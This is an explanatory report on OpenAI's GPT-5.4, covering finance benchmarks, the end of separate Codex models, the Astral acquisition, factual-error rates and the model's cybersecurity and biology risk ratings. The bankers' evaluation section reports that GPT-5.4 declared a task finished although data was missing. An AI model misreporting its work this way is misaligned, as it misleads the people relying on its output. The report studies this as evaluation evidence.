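| FinanceAgent v1.1 | 59.5% | 54.0% | 56.0% | 61.5% |
| OfficeQA | 63.1% | 65.1% | 68.1% | – |

The internal test consists of spreadsheet tasks that a junior investment banker might do, such as building a three-statement model with proper formatting and citations. This kind of workbook links forecasts of a company's income statement, balance sheet and cash flow. GPT-5 had scored 43.7%. The Decoder also reported 64.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

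These gains are large, and OpenAI said it had worked with finance practitioners to improve GPT-5.4 on this kind of work. But it hasn't published the tasks, their number or the grading rules. The 87.3% is a mean score, so it probably includes partial credit and isn't the share of workbooks that were correct.

FinanceAgent, from the testing company Vals AI, tests how well a model does financial research. One task is to compare the number of shares Netflix bought back in the fourth quarter of 2023 with the number in the fourth quarter of 2024. The model has to find two annual reports in the database of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, add up three months of purchases from each, and calculate the percentage change, a fall of about 79%. Other tasks include comparing a company's revenue with its earlier forecasts and working out how much a company could spend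 on acquisitions.

Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu (2025) built the 537 original questions in *Finance Agent Benchmark* with people from banks, hedge funds and private equity firms. An expert took about 17 minutes to answer one. A grading model checks that each answer includes every key point in the expert's answer, and also checks for contradictions. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* describes a revised version with checked data and clearer dates. Its published results are based on 337 private questions.

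GPT-5.4 scored 3.5 points lower than GPT-5.2 on this test, a difference of roughly 12 answers if OpenAI's figures come from the same 337 questions. Bigeard and colleagues gave margins of about two points for the leading models on all 537 questions, and the margins would be wider on 337. The apparent decline may therefore be chance, but there is no sign here of the big improvement seen on the banking test. By May 2026, Vals AI listed Claude Opus 4.7 first with 64.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 60.1%, so Opus 4.6 scored higher than GPT-5.4 here after scoring much lower on OpenAI's test.

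OfficeQA, from the software company Databricks, tests whether a model can find and use numbers in a large archive of US Treasury Bulletins going back to 1939. The issues before 1996 are scans of paper, and later issues often revise earlier statistics. According to VentureBeat, the 246 questions range from looking up one value to statistical calculations across several years, sometimes adjusted for inflation.

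GPT-5.4's five-point gain over GPT-5.2 is about 12 questions if OpenAI used the full set. On the 133 hardest questions, none of the agents tested in *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), including GPT-5.4 running in Codex, reached 50%. Converting the documents into a cleaner, structured form raised the agents' scores by an average of 16% in relative terms, so part of the difficulty was reading the pages.

The three results can all be true because the tests measure different skills. A banker's workbook can earn credit for sound structure, formulas and layout, which are close to programming, and GPT-5.3-Codex had already achieved much of the gain. A question about a filing usually has one right answer, and a response that uses the wrong quarter's figure gets no credit, however well organized it is. GPT-5.4 Pro did worse than the standard model on the spreadsheets but 5.5 points better on FinanceAgent. Its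 extra computation may help more with searching and checking than with building a workbook.

### What bankers thought of its work

The best outside evidence on GPT-5.4 comes from *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026). The researchers worked with 502 current and former investment bankers to create 100 tasks based on real requests. The tasks took bankers five hours on average and up to 21 hours. A task might require a consistent workbook, slide deck and memo, and the model has to gather some of the data and choose a suitable method itself.

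GPT-5.4 ranked first among nine models but failed almost half of the grading criteria. Bankers rated a selection of the models' work and judged none of it "sendable as-is". Lau and colleagues used those ratings to set a pass mark for their automatic grader, at roughly the level where the work needs only light edits. GPT-5.4 passed 16% of the tasks, and only 13% when it had to pass in all three attempts. It met all of the bankers' critical criteria in just 2% of tasks.

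Some of the mistakes were basic ones for a banker. In a merger workbook, GPT-5.4 added $75 million of cost savings to revenue instead of subtracting it from expenses. In another task, it requested the same unavailable filing more than ten times, ignored an error message that suggested another method, and reported the task as finished even though data was missing. Lau and colleagues classified 41% of its failures as faulty code or formulas, 27% as faulty reasoning, 18% as giving up on finding data, and 13% as made-up figures.

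GPT-5.4 was unusually good with spreadsheets compared with the other models. Claude Opus 4.6 made more presentable files, but it typed in most of the key values instead of calculating them with formulas. This is the "0.08" problem from the valuation example on a much larger scale, and Lau and colleagues call it "absolutely unacceptable" in investment banking.

They ran GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort in an open-source agent program, while OpenAI ran its tests at xhigh by default. But the gap between 87.3% and 16% probably exists mainly because a mean score and a pass rate measure different things, and because these tasks were broader. Models also did better when bankers added industry conventions and layout instructions to the request, which would probably help users of the add-in too.

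### Claude and Copilot in Excel

OpenAI entered this market after Anthropic, which, as Nolan noted, had launched Claude for Financial Services in July 2025. eMarketer's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT tools for financial services* described the new add-in as a direct competitor to Claude in Excel, which works in much the same way. According to Anthropic, Claude's add-in reads the cells, formulas and sheets of the open workbook and highlights every change it makes, and the user can reverse its edits with Excel's undo command.

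Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, is built into Excel and can also plan and carry out multi-step edits. Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?* advises against using it for decisions in sensitive areas such as finance. OpenAI advertised ChatGPT for Excel for this kind of work, although its help page also says that the output isn't financial advice and that users should verify it.

### After the beta

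GPT-5.4 powered the add-in for two months at most. On April 22, 2026, OpenAI released a beta for Google Sheets and added data connections and skills to both versions. Analysts could then use connected services without leaving the workbook, and the default skills included one for financial modeling. On May 5, OpenAI ended the beta, opened both add-ins to all ChatGPT plans, including the free one, and switched them to GPT-5.5.

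By July, the Excel add-in also worked in PowerPoint, according to the *ChatGPT* page on Microsoft Marketplace. The page still warns that ChatGPT may edit or delete content by mistake if a request is unclear. Codex can now also work on an open Excel workbook through the add-in and combine the workbook with code and other files on the user's computer.

Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, tested the add-in itself in the web version of Excel, by then with GPT-5.6 Sol. They gave more than 20 combinations of models and software 101 workbooks to build from scratch. To pass, a workbook had to answer every question correctly and break very few professional conventions. The best combination, GPT-6 Astra in Codex, passed 16%. (The match with GPT-5.4's pass rate on the bankers' tasks is a coincidence, since the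 tasks and the pass rules are different.)

Poeltl and colleagues found that workbooks from OpenAI's and Anthropic's Excel add-ins were harder to audit than those the same models made in the companies' own apps. The add-in workbooks often lacked sources for assumptions and notes explaining the formulas. ChatGPT for Excel usually tied the whole timeline to one start date, so a user could shift a forecast's dates by changing a single cell. But on a task that required ten years of daily accounts, it built the balance sheet incorrectly and misstated the company's cash by about 47 million.

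## What happened to OpenAI's separate coding models?

OpenAI merged its coding models into its general ones with GPT-5.4 and has not added a new Codex-branded model to its API since. GPT-5.4 programmed about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex, and the differences between their scores on OpenAI's two coding tests are too small to rank them. The Codex tool continued under the same name. Two weeks after GPT-5.4 launched, OpenAI agreed to buy Astral, whose software millions of Python programmers use.

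### Six Codex models in five months

OpenAI released a small model for Codex in May 2025, a month after the first version of the tool. The main series began that September. OpenAI's changelog gives these dates for the API:

| General model | Released | Coding version | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | GPT-5-Codex | September 23, 2025 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 13, 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | November 13, 2025 |
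| | | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | December 4, 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | January 14, 2026 |
| None | – | GPT-5.3-Codex | February 24, 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 5, 2026 | None | – |

OpenAI described GPT-5.2-Codex as a version of GPT-5.2 adapted for agentic coding in Codex or similar tools. A coding agent has to run commands, read error messages and work on a task for a long time. A model for ChatGPT also has to explain things well and answer many kinds of questions. Keeping a separate version probably let OpenAI train heavily for agentic coding without making the ChatGPT model worse.

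With separate models, a developer building an agent to research tax rules and then write a program to apply them had to choose between the model that was better at research and the one that was better at coding. The coding model could also come out weeks after the general one, as happened with GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI promises only three months' notice before it retires a Codex model, compared with six for a general one.

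By March 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex was already good at general work, so there was less reason to keep separate lines of coding and general models. OpenAI brought that model's coding ability into GPT-5.4 but didn't say outright that the Codex line was over. On launch day, Willison wondered whether a GPT-5.4-Codex would follow.

### Did GPT-5.4 lose any coding ability?

OpenAI reported two coding scores:

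| Test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (public tasks) | 55.6% | 56.8% | 57.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 62.2% | 77.3% | 75.1% |

SWE-Bench Pro, from the company Scale, tests whether a model can make a realistic change to an existing codebase. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects. The model gets the project as it was before a real change and a description of what to fix or add. It then edits the code, often in several files. To succeed, the edited code has to pass tests that failed before the edit, without breaking tests that already passed.

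GPT-5.4 leads GPT-5.3-Codex by 0.9 points, or about seven tasks. Suppose the two models got different results on 71 tasks, with GPT-5.4 solving 39 and GPT-5.3-Codex solving the other 32. If the models were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance nearly half the time. So the result is good evidence that the two are close, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.4 is better.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, such as setting up a web server, compiling an old program or training a small machine-learning model. Each task runs in its own isolated environment, and tests check the final state. These tasks are closer to what an agent in Codex usually does, since much of the difficulty is in installing software, reading errors and trying another approach.

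Here GPT-5.4 scored 2.2 points lower, or about two fewer tasks on average. None of the three scores corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 89, so OpenAI probably averaged several runs. Five runs, or 445 attempts per model, would fit all three scores, with GPT-5.4 succeeding 334 times and GPT-5.3-Codex 344 times. If both models had an even chance of solving 20 of the tasks, luck alone would produce a gap of ten or more attempts about 18% of the time. There may have been a slight decline, but a gap this small is weak evidence of it.

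OpenAI gave no margin of error for either test. Its wording was fairly careful. It said GPT-5.4 "matches or outperforms" GPT-5.3-Codex on SWE-Bench Pro and didn't mention Terminal-Bench in its text. Willison wrote that GPT-5.4 beat the coding model on all the relevant benchmarks, but the Terminal-Bench score contradicts this.

Compared with GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 15.1 points higher on Terminal-Bench and GPT-5.4 scored 12.9 points higher. GPT-5.4, the general model, therefore has most of the coding line's advantage at command-line work. SWE-Bench Pro results are little evidence either way, because all three models scored within about two points of one another.

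In OpenAI's launch post, one customer said GPT-5.4 led its internal benchmarks and that its engineers found the model "more natural and assertive" and quick to run work in parallel. Zapier, which makes task-automation software, said GPT-5.4 had finished jobs that earlier models left unfinished. OpenAI selected both quotations, and neither includes a score or a comparison with GPT-5.3-Codex by name.

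OpenAI also said GPT-5.4 was better than all its earlier models at complex front-end work, meaning the parts of a website or app that people see and use. It based this on internal testing and published no score. Codex could check this kind of work with the Playwright skill.

### Faster answers and fast mode

The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning, and computer use* described the coding gains as modest and speed as the real advantage. OpenAI made two separate claims about speed.

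OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.4 finishes SWE-Bench Pro tasks sooner than GPT-5.3-Codex at every level of reasoning effort. It simulated the time needed to read the input, write the output and run the code, based on how its models behave in ordinary use. OpenAI warned that real times could vary substantially.

The second claim concerns fast mode, which Codex users turn on by typing "/fast". It makes GPT-5.4 produce tokens up to 1.5 times as fast. OpenAI said the model and its intelligence stay the same, so the extra speed comes from how OpenAI runs the model. In February, the company had similarly made GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex about 40% faster without changing either model.

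A job doesn't finish 1.5 times as fast, though, because the model spends only part of the time writing. Suppose a ten-minute job has six minutes of writing and four minutes of running tests. Fast mode cuts the writing to four minutes, so the whole job takes eight minutes, or 20% less time. API customers could get the same speed through "priority processing", which cost twice the standard price, at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens.

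OpenAI has since increased speeds much further. In July 2026, it replaced priority processing in the API with a fast mode that ran GPT-5.6 Sol up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. In August, it announced an "Ultrafast" mode that would run the same model at up to 14 times the standard speed. In the ten-minute example, Ultrafast would reduce the writing to less than half a minute, and the tests would take up about 90% of the remaining time.

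### What Astral makes

OpenAI (2026) announced on March 19 that it would acquire Astral, which is best known for three free tools for the programming language Python:

- uv installs Python itself and the packages (ready-made pieces of code) that a project needs. It also keeps each project's packages separate, so that they don't interfere with one another.
- Ruff is a linter and formatter. It points out suspicious code and gives the code a consistent layout.
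- ty is a type checker. It looks for places where a program uses the wrong kind of data, such as text where it needs a number.

Suppose Codex is adding a currency converter to a Python program. It can use uv to install a package for exchange rates and record the exact version, so the program will work the same way on another computer. Ruff might point out a line that the program no longer needs, and ty might report that the converter needs a number but will receive the text "12.50". Codex can fix both problems before it runs the program.

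Astral writes its tools in Rust, which is harder to use than Python but produces much faster programs. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI acquires open-source Python tooling startup Astral* (2026), the company says the tools run 10 to 100 times as fast as competing products, and several million developers use them. uv alone had more than 126 million downloads in the month before the deal. Automated systems often download it again for every test, so it has far fewer users than downloads.

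Neither company disclosed the price.

### Why OpenAI wanted it

OpenAI said it wanted Codex to go beyond writing code and become an agent that could plan a change, run the tools, check the results and maintain the software afterwards. Codex had more than two million weekly users at the time, triple the number at the start of the year.

Astral's founder, Charlie Marsh, explained more fully why the company joined OpenAI in Talk Python's *Astral joins OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI uses a lot of Python and Rust and was already a big user of Astral's tools, so part of the job was to help OpenAI's own programmers work faster. Marsh also wanted to learn how programming tools should change when agents do much of the work. He thought that would be easier if the same company could design the model, the tools and the software connecting them.

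Willison (2026), in *Thoughts on OpenAI acquiring Astral and uv/ruff/ty*, doubted that building Ruff or ty into Codex would make much difference, because a user can simply tell an agent to run them. He thought OpenAI wanted the people as well as the products. The command-line version of Codex is written in Rust, and Astral employed some of the best Rust programmers in the industry. He warned that an acquisition made for both reasons can later become one for the staff alone.

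Willison also compared the deal with Anthropic's purchase of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, in December 2025. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, already depended on Bun, so Anthropic had an obvious reason to maintain it. Codex didn't depend on uv in the same way. His worst case was that OpenAI might use its ownership of uv against Anthropic, whose customers also write Python.

### Promises and reactions

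OpenAI said it planned to support Astral's open-source products after the deal closed. Marsh made a firmer promise in Astral's announcement, to "keep building in the open". Neither company said how long the support would last or how many people would work on the open-source tools.

The licenses offer firmer protection. They let anyone copy the code, change it and publish their own version, which programmers call a fork. OpenAI could neglect the tools or put new features in a paid product, but people could still use and improve the existing code. Astral engineer Douglas Creager said on the day of the announcement that nobody could guarantee what would happen years later, but that the worst outcome would be "fork and move on".

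Python developers disagreed about how much that was worth. In *Thoughts on OpenAI acquiring Astral and uv/ruff/ty*, a discussion on Python's forum that took its title from Willison's post, some were angry or sad about the buyer, others wanted to wait and see, and several said Astral had earned their trust. The longest argument was about whether volunteers could take over uv. One participant said there were plenty of candidates, since 536 people had contributed to it. Another found that only 57 accounts had made at least five contributions. Excluding two bots, Anthropic's Claude, and nine Astral employees left 45, and many of those people might not have the time.

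OpenAI had a reason to pay even if forking was a realistic option, because a fork wouldn't have come with Astral's programmers. So someone else in the discussion wasn't quite right to argue that the payment showed forking was unrealistic. But the payment does suggest that the code is worth much less without the people who understand it.

The developers of competing tools were calmer. A developer of pip, Python's standard package installer, listed uv's main advantages in a second thread, *OpenAI to acquire Astral*, and argued that other tools could catch up on most of them. For example, pip could share one copy of a package among several projects, as uv does, and work on a better way to choose compatible versions was already under way. Others replied that much of uv's appeal was having everything in one simple tool. Several thought uv mainly showed how much a paid, full-time team could achieve.

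The more specific worry in that thread was about python-build-standalone, a lesser-known Astral project. It supplies ready-to-run copies of Python, which uv downloads when a user needs a new version and which other packaging tools also use. One participant thought it would be a real problem for a single company to own such an important source of Python, especially a company with OpenAI's public image. A Python developer who had been leading an effort since October 2025 to bring this work into the main Python project said the effort would continue.

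### After the deal closed

The purchase needed regulatory approval and has since closed, probably around the beginning of May 2026. Marsh said in an interview recorded on June 2 that his team had joined OpenAI about a month earlier. He still leads the Astral team, now within the Codex group.

Marsh said the tools' release rate had stayed roughly the same since before the acquisition. The team was working through a backlog of popular requests, and a stable version of ty was due later in the year. OpenAI's large and varied codebase gave the team a much harder test for ty than Astral's own code had. He thought the team might publish more open-source software at OpenAI than it would have independently, because it no longer had to build a business around its work.

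OpenAI is closing pyx, a service Astral had been selling that distributed companies' private packages and made software for graphics chips easier to install. About a quarter of Astral's team had worked on it. Willison had noticed that neither announcement mentioned pyx. Marsh said the team would publish its work on graphics chips for free.

Marsh now works for OpenAI and had joined only a month before he spoke. He acknowledged that skeptics would judge the team by what it did over time. The code is public, so they can at least check the release rate themselves.

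He had barely used agents to build software until about December 2025, but by June he hadn't typed code in an editor for months. He said that for a while he had submitted bad changes that he believed were good. Agents had also created more work for his team, because anyone could now produce a plausible change to uv with almost no effort, while an Astral programmer still needed about an hour to read and understand it.

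### No new Codex models

The merger has lasted so far. OpenAI's API changelog, whose entries run to November 5, 2026, lists no Codex-branded model after GPT-5.3-Codex, and GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 all reached the API without a separate coding version. The changelog wouldn't include a model that OpenAI offered only inside Codex, as it did with GPT-5.3-Codex for the first 19 days.

OpenAI plans to shut down gpt-5.3-codex in the API on April 1, 2027, and recommends a general model, GPT-6 Sol, as the replacement. Developers now choose between models mainly on ability and price. In the GPT-5.6 family, for instance, Sol is the most capable, Luna is the cheapest and Terra is in between.

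OpenAI still offers specialized models for security work (GPT-6 Cyber) and biology (GPT-6 Rosalind), both with restricted access. A capable model could do serious harm in these fields, and a separate model also lets OpenAI control who uses it. Ordinary programming doesn't need that kind of control.

Codex has become a larger product. In September 2026, OpenAI released a test version of the Agents API, which runs developers' agents on Codex's software. On November 4, it announced another purchase for Codex, Pierre Computer Company, whose software the Codex app already used to display files and code changes.

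## Does GPT-5.4 make fewer factual errors?

GPT-5.4 probably makes fewer factual errors than GPT-5.2. OpenAI tested both models on prompts that had already led to errors, and reported that GPT-5.4's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false and its full answers were 18% less likely to contain any error. In an independent test of factual knowledge, GPT-5.4 answered many questions correctly, but it rarely declined to answer when it lacked the correct answer.

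### Two ways to count errors

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. OpenAI reports both the share of claims that are false and the share of answers that contain an error. Suppose a model gives ten answers with ten claims each, and the only errors are two false claims in one answer. Then 2% of its claims are false, but 10% of its answers contain an error.

OpenAI published only relative figures for GPT-5.4's factual errors. A 33% reduction in false claims could mean a drop from 30% to 20% or from 0.3% to 0.2%, which would feel very different to a user. The GPT-5.4 system card has no section on hallucinations that would give the actual rates.

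AIgazine, citing GPT-5.2's system card, reported that 0.8% of the model's claims were incorrect and 5.8% of its responses had at least one major error on prompts resembling ordinary ChatGPT conversations. If GPT-5.4's relative gains also held on such prompts, about 0.5% of its claims would be incorrect and about 4.8% of its responses would have a major error.

Absolute error rates depend heavily on the test. AIgazine reported that 1.1% of claims by GPT-5 Thinking, an earlier model, were incorrect. OpenAI's 2025 chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* showed a rate of 4.5% for the same model.

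### Prompts that had already caused errors

In March, OpenAI said only that users had flagged factual errors in responses to these prompts. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) describes this kind of test more fully. The conversations came from users of earlier OpenAI models, and OpenAI meant them to be especially prone to hallucination, "not a representative slice" of what people ask.

Choosing prompts this way can favor a new model. Suppose two equally good models answer the same 100 questions. Each gets 10 wrong, but they have only 5 of those questions in common. A tester then reruns both models on just the 10 questions the first one missed. If both repeat their mistakes, the first model fails all 10 and the second fails 5, so the second appears to make half as many errors.

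OpenAI didn't say which models' answers users had flagged, so it's unclear how much this helped GPT-5.4. The advantage could be large if most of the answers came from GPT-5.2, but if most came from older models, GPT-5.2 would have had much of the same advantage.

The test is still useful for finding out whether OpenAI fixed problems that had annoyed its users. It can't cover errors that nobody noticed, and those may do more harm.

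OpenAI had made a similar claim two days earlier for GPT-5.3 Instant. VentureBeat reported a 26.8% reduction in hallucinations for that model and wrote that OpenAI was now promoting reliability more than speed or token savings.

### Why answers improved less than claims

At first sight, 33% and 18% don't fit together well. Suppose every answer contains 20 claims, each with a 2% chance of being false, and one error doesn't make another more likely. The chance that an answer has at least one error is

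1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

Cutting the error rate by a third, to about 1.33%, lowers this to

1 − 0.9867²⁰ ≈ 24%

That is a fall of about 29%, much more than the 18% OpenAI reported. At least one of the assumptions must therefore be wrong.

The starting error rate may have been much higher than 2%, since the prompts were chosen because they cause errors. At 8%, about 81% of GPT-5.2's answers would contain an error, compared with 67% of GPT-5.4's, a relative fall of 18%. Many answers would contain several errors, so removing one wouldn't make them correct.

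GPT-5.4 may also have made more claims per answer. If 2% of claims were false to begin with, an increase from an average of 20 claims per answer to 23.6 would be enough to limit the drop in answers containing an error to 18%. The number of false claims per answer would then fall by about 21%, not 33%. OpenAI didn't publish the number of claims, but it gave this explanation for a similar gap in GPT-5.5's results.

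Errors may come in groups. A model that confuses two companies with the same name might get the founder, headquarters and revenue wrong in a single answer. If GPT-5.4 corrected only one of these errors, its share of false claims would fall, but the answer would still contain errors.

OpenAI's figures don't show how much each of these contributed. The 18% figure matters more to someone who needs every statement in a report to be right.

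### Health questions

OpenAI also tested GPT-5.4 on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations. Each conversation has its own grading criteria, which can include asking for missing information as well as getting the facts right. HealthBench also has a harder version and a "Consensus" version that uses only criteria physicians agreed on.

GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than GPT-5.2 on the first two and better on the third. When OpenAI ran the tests again for the GPT-5.5 system card in April, GPT-5.4 was further behind:

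| | GPT-5.2, March | GPT-5.4, March | GPT-5.2, April | GPT-5.4, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 63.3% | 62.6% | 56.8% | 54.0% |
| Hard | 42.0% | 40.1% | 34.3% | 29.1% |
| Consensus | 94.5% | 96.6% | 94.4% | 96.3% |
| Average answer on HealthBench | 2,676 characters | 3,311 characters | 2,645 characters | 2,275 characters |

The April scores include a correction for length, because a longer answer has more chances to satisfy the criteria. On the main test, OpenAI subtracted 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. In March, GPT-5.4 scored nearly the same as GPT-5.2, but its answers were 24% longer. Applying the April correction to the March scores gives about 59% for GPT-5.2 and 55% for GPT-5.4, though this is a rough estimate because OpenAI had updated the test in the meantime.

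By April, GPT-5.4's answers were 14% shorter than GPT-5.2's. OpenAI said it tests the latest versions of its older models, but it didn't explain this change.

OpenAI reports a specific weakness in its system card: GPT-5.4 asked for missing information much less often than GPT-5.2. If a parent asks how much of a painkiller to give a child and doesn't mention the child's weight, the model should ask for it. A model that assumes a typical weight might state the correct dose for that weight but still recommend too much for this child. But OpenAI also found that GPT-5.4 was more precise when it already had enough information, and better at asking questions before it referred someone to a doctor.

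GPT-5.4 also scored higher than GPT-5.2 on HealthBench Professional, a test of work for clinicians, with 48.1% versus 45.9% after the length correction. Clinicians may be more likely to include the relevant details from the start.

### Knowing more and guessing less

A model can avoid a wrong answer by knowing the right one or by admitting that it doesn't know, but most tests measure only the first. According to brainai-pro's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI argued in September 2025 that tests which count only correct answers encourage guessing, and that models should earn credit for declining to answer when they are unsure.

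Artificial Analysis designed *AA-Omniscience* to measure both. It has 6,000 questions in six fields, which a language model generated from academic and industry sources. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer doesn't lower it. Guessing therefore raises a model's expected score only if the chance of being right is above 50%. A guess with a 30% chance of being right would raise the expected score on an ordinary test, but lowers it here.

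Artificial Analysis (2025) accepts that trying something that might not work can be useful in coding. A programmer can run the code to see whether it fails, but a made-up date is harder to spot because it usually looks like a real one.

According to AIgazine, GPT-5.4 answered roughly 50% of the questions correctly and had a "hallucination rate" of close to 89%. That rate is the share of questions it answered wrongly out of all those it either answered wrongly or declined. Out of 100 questions, GPT-5.4 would get about 50 right and 44 wrong, and decline about six.

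Those figures imply a main score of about +6. In *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade*, a March 2026 review, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported scores of +10 for GPT-5.4, +14 for Claude Opus 4.6 and +33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two sources may have used results from different dates or settings. Even at +10, with 50 right answers out of 100, GPT-5.4 would have answered 40 questions wrong and declined only ten.

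GPT-5.4 would have scored much higher if it had declined more of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. With the same number of correct answers, declining 72% of those questions would have left it with 14 wrong answers and a score of +36.

These results compare GPT-5.4 with its competitors, so they don't contradict OpenAI's claim that it makes fewer errors than GPT-5.2. They also test a model's recall, whereas GPT-5.4 can search the web in ChatGPT. The results are still a good reason to check any specific name, date or figure that GPT-5.4 gives without a source, however confident the answer sounds.

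Often the user supplies a document containing the facts, and the model only has to read them correctly. On OmniDocBench, a test of converting documents into text, GPT-5.4's average error was 0.109, 22% lower than GPT-5.2's 0.140 (zero is a perfect match). OpenAI ran the test with reasoning effort set to "none", the default, so developers could get this improvement without paying for extra reasoning.

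### What early users noticed

ZDNET's *I tested GPT-5.4, and the answers were really good* is a hands-on review of GPT-5.4 Thinking on the $20-a-month Plus plan. The reviewer used longer and more demanding prompts than in earlier ChatGPT tests. The reviewer found the text strong and the analysis deeper than earlier models', but GPT-5.4 sometimes answered questions the reviewer hadn't asked. Formatting and image generation were weaker than the writing.

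Answering extra questions adds claims that the user has to check, even though it isn't a factual error. If GPT-5.4 did the same on OpenAI's prompts, that would help explain why accuracy improved less for whole answers than for single claims.

The users Mowshowitz quoted mostly liked the model's research. One called it precise and "not prone to errors". Another, Matt Shumer, who considered GPT-5.4 the best model in the world, asked it to plan a trip. The itinerary looked perfect at first, but it included places that would be full of students on spring break. A count of false claims would miss this problem, because every statement in such a plan could be true.

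These impressions come from people who chose their own prompts and did not count errors, so they are better evidence of what GPT-5.4 was like to use than of how often it was wrong.

### Later OpenAI models

GPT-5.5 continued this pattern. On conversations that users had flagged, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.5's claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's, while its responses contained an error only 3% less often. The first figure probably means 23% less likely to be false. Taken literally, it would mean at least 19% of GPT-5.4's claims were wrong, since GPT-5.5 can't be right more than 100% of the time.

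If the prompts were comparable in both tests, GPT-5.5's claims were about 48% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, but its answers were only about 20% less likely to contain an error. OpenAI said GPT-5.5 tended to make more claims per response. These longer or denser answers therefore offset much of the gain in accuracy per claim.

GPT-5.5 also knew more. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed it first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, with 57%. Its hallucination rate was 86%, according to arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a developer's blog post that cites Artificial Analysis. For 100 questions, the rates work out roughly as follows:

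| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50 | 44 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 |

GPT-5.5 gave about seven fewer wrong answers because it answered about seven more questions correctly. It responded that it didn't know hardly any more often.

Some other companies' models guessed much less often than GPT-5.5. The same post gives hallucination rates of 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights. But DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 94%, guessed even more often than GPT-5.5. The post attributes the guessing to size, arguing that models trained on huge amounts of factual text learn to always give an answer. How a company trains its model to handle uncertainty probably matters more, since Fable 5 guessed far less often than GPT-5.5 even though the post describes it as one of the biggest models in the world.

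GPT-5.5 scored 56.5% on HealthBench, a test of health questions, after the length correction. That was 2.5 points above GPT-5.4 but slightly below GPT-5.2 (56.8%) and GPT-5 (57.7%). OpenAI revised its published HealthBench results for GPT-6 Astra on September 22, 2026, nearly three weeks after the model's release. The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes the error to misconfigured tests.

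## How dangerous did OpenAI judge GPT-5.4's capabilities to be?

OpenAI judged GPT-5.4 capable enough in biology and chemistry, and in cybersecurity, to need special safeguards. It applied the cybersecurity safeguards as a precaution, because the model did well enough in tests that OpenAI couldn't rule out that it could help someone carry out a major cyberattack. OpenAI concluded that the model's ability to automate AI research was below the level of concern.

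### What "High" means

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its policy on severe harm. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework tracks three areas of ability and sets two thresholds in each. A model reaches the High threshold if it would significantly increase an existing danger, and the Critical threshold if it would create a new kind of danger.

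| Area | What a High model could do | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Give people with basic relevant training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Treated as High |
| Cybersecurity | Remove the bottlenecks that limit cyberattacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of important software flaws | Treated as High |
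| AI self-improvement | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Below High |

These ratings describe what a model can do, not how much danger remains once safeguards are in place. OpenAI may release a model rated High in biology or cybersecurity only with safeguards against misuse that "sufficiently minimize" the risk and with security controls, for example against theft of the model. A model rated High in self-improvement needs only the security controls. Before OpenAI uses a model rated High in cybersecurity widely inside the company, it also needs safeguards against harmful actions by the model itself.

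A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards. Management can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and makes the final decision.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, a month before GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 was the first general-purpose one.

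### Why OpenAI couldn't rule out High in cybersecurity

OpenAI looked at past cyberattacks that had caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills. The attackers had to find advanced, usable flaws, carry out an attack from beginning to end, and work consistently enough to do damage on a large scale or avoid discovery. OpenAI uses one test for each skill:

| Test | What the model does | GPT-5.4's score |
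|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | Solves professional-level security puzzles, with 12 attempts at each | 88.2% |
| CVE-Bench | Finds and uses real flaws in web applications inside an isolated environment, scored on single attempts | 86.3% |
| Cyber range | Carries out multi-step operations in a simulated network, with 16 attempts at each | 73.3% |

OpenAI calls success on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating. A model with High ability should pass them all, so failing any of them would be good reason to rule out High. But a model could pass them all and still be unable to carry out a serious attack, because the puzzles have prepared solutions, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the simulated networks have no defenders and fewer distractions than real ones. GPT-5.4 passed all three tests, so OpenAI could no longer use them to rule out High.

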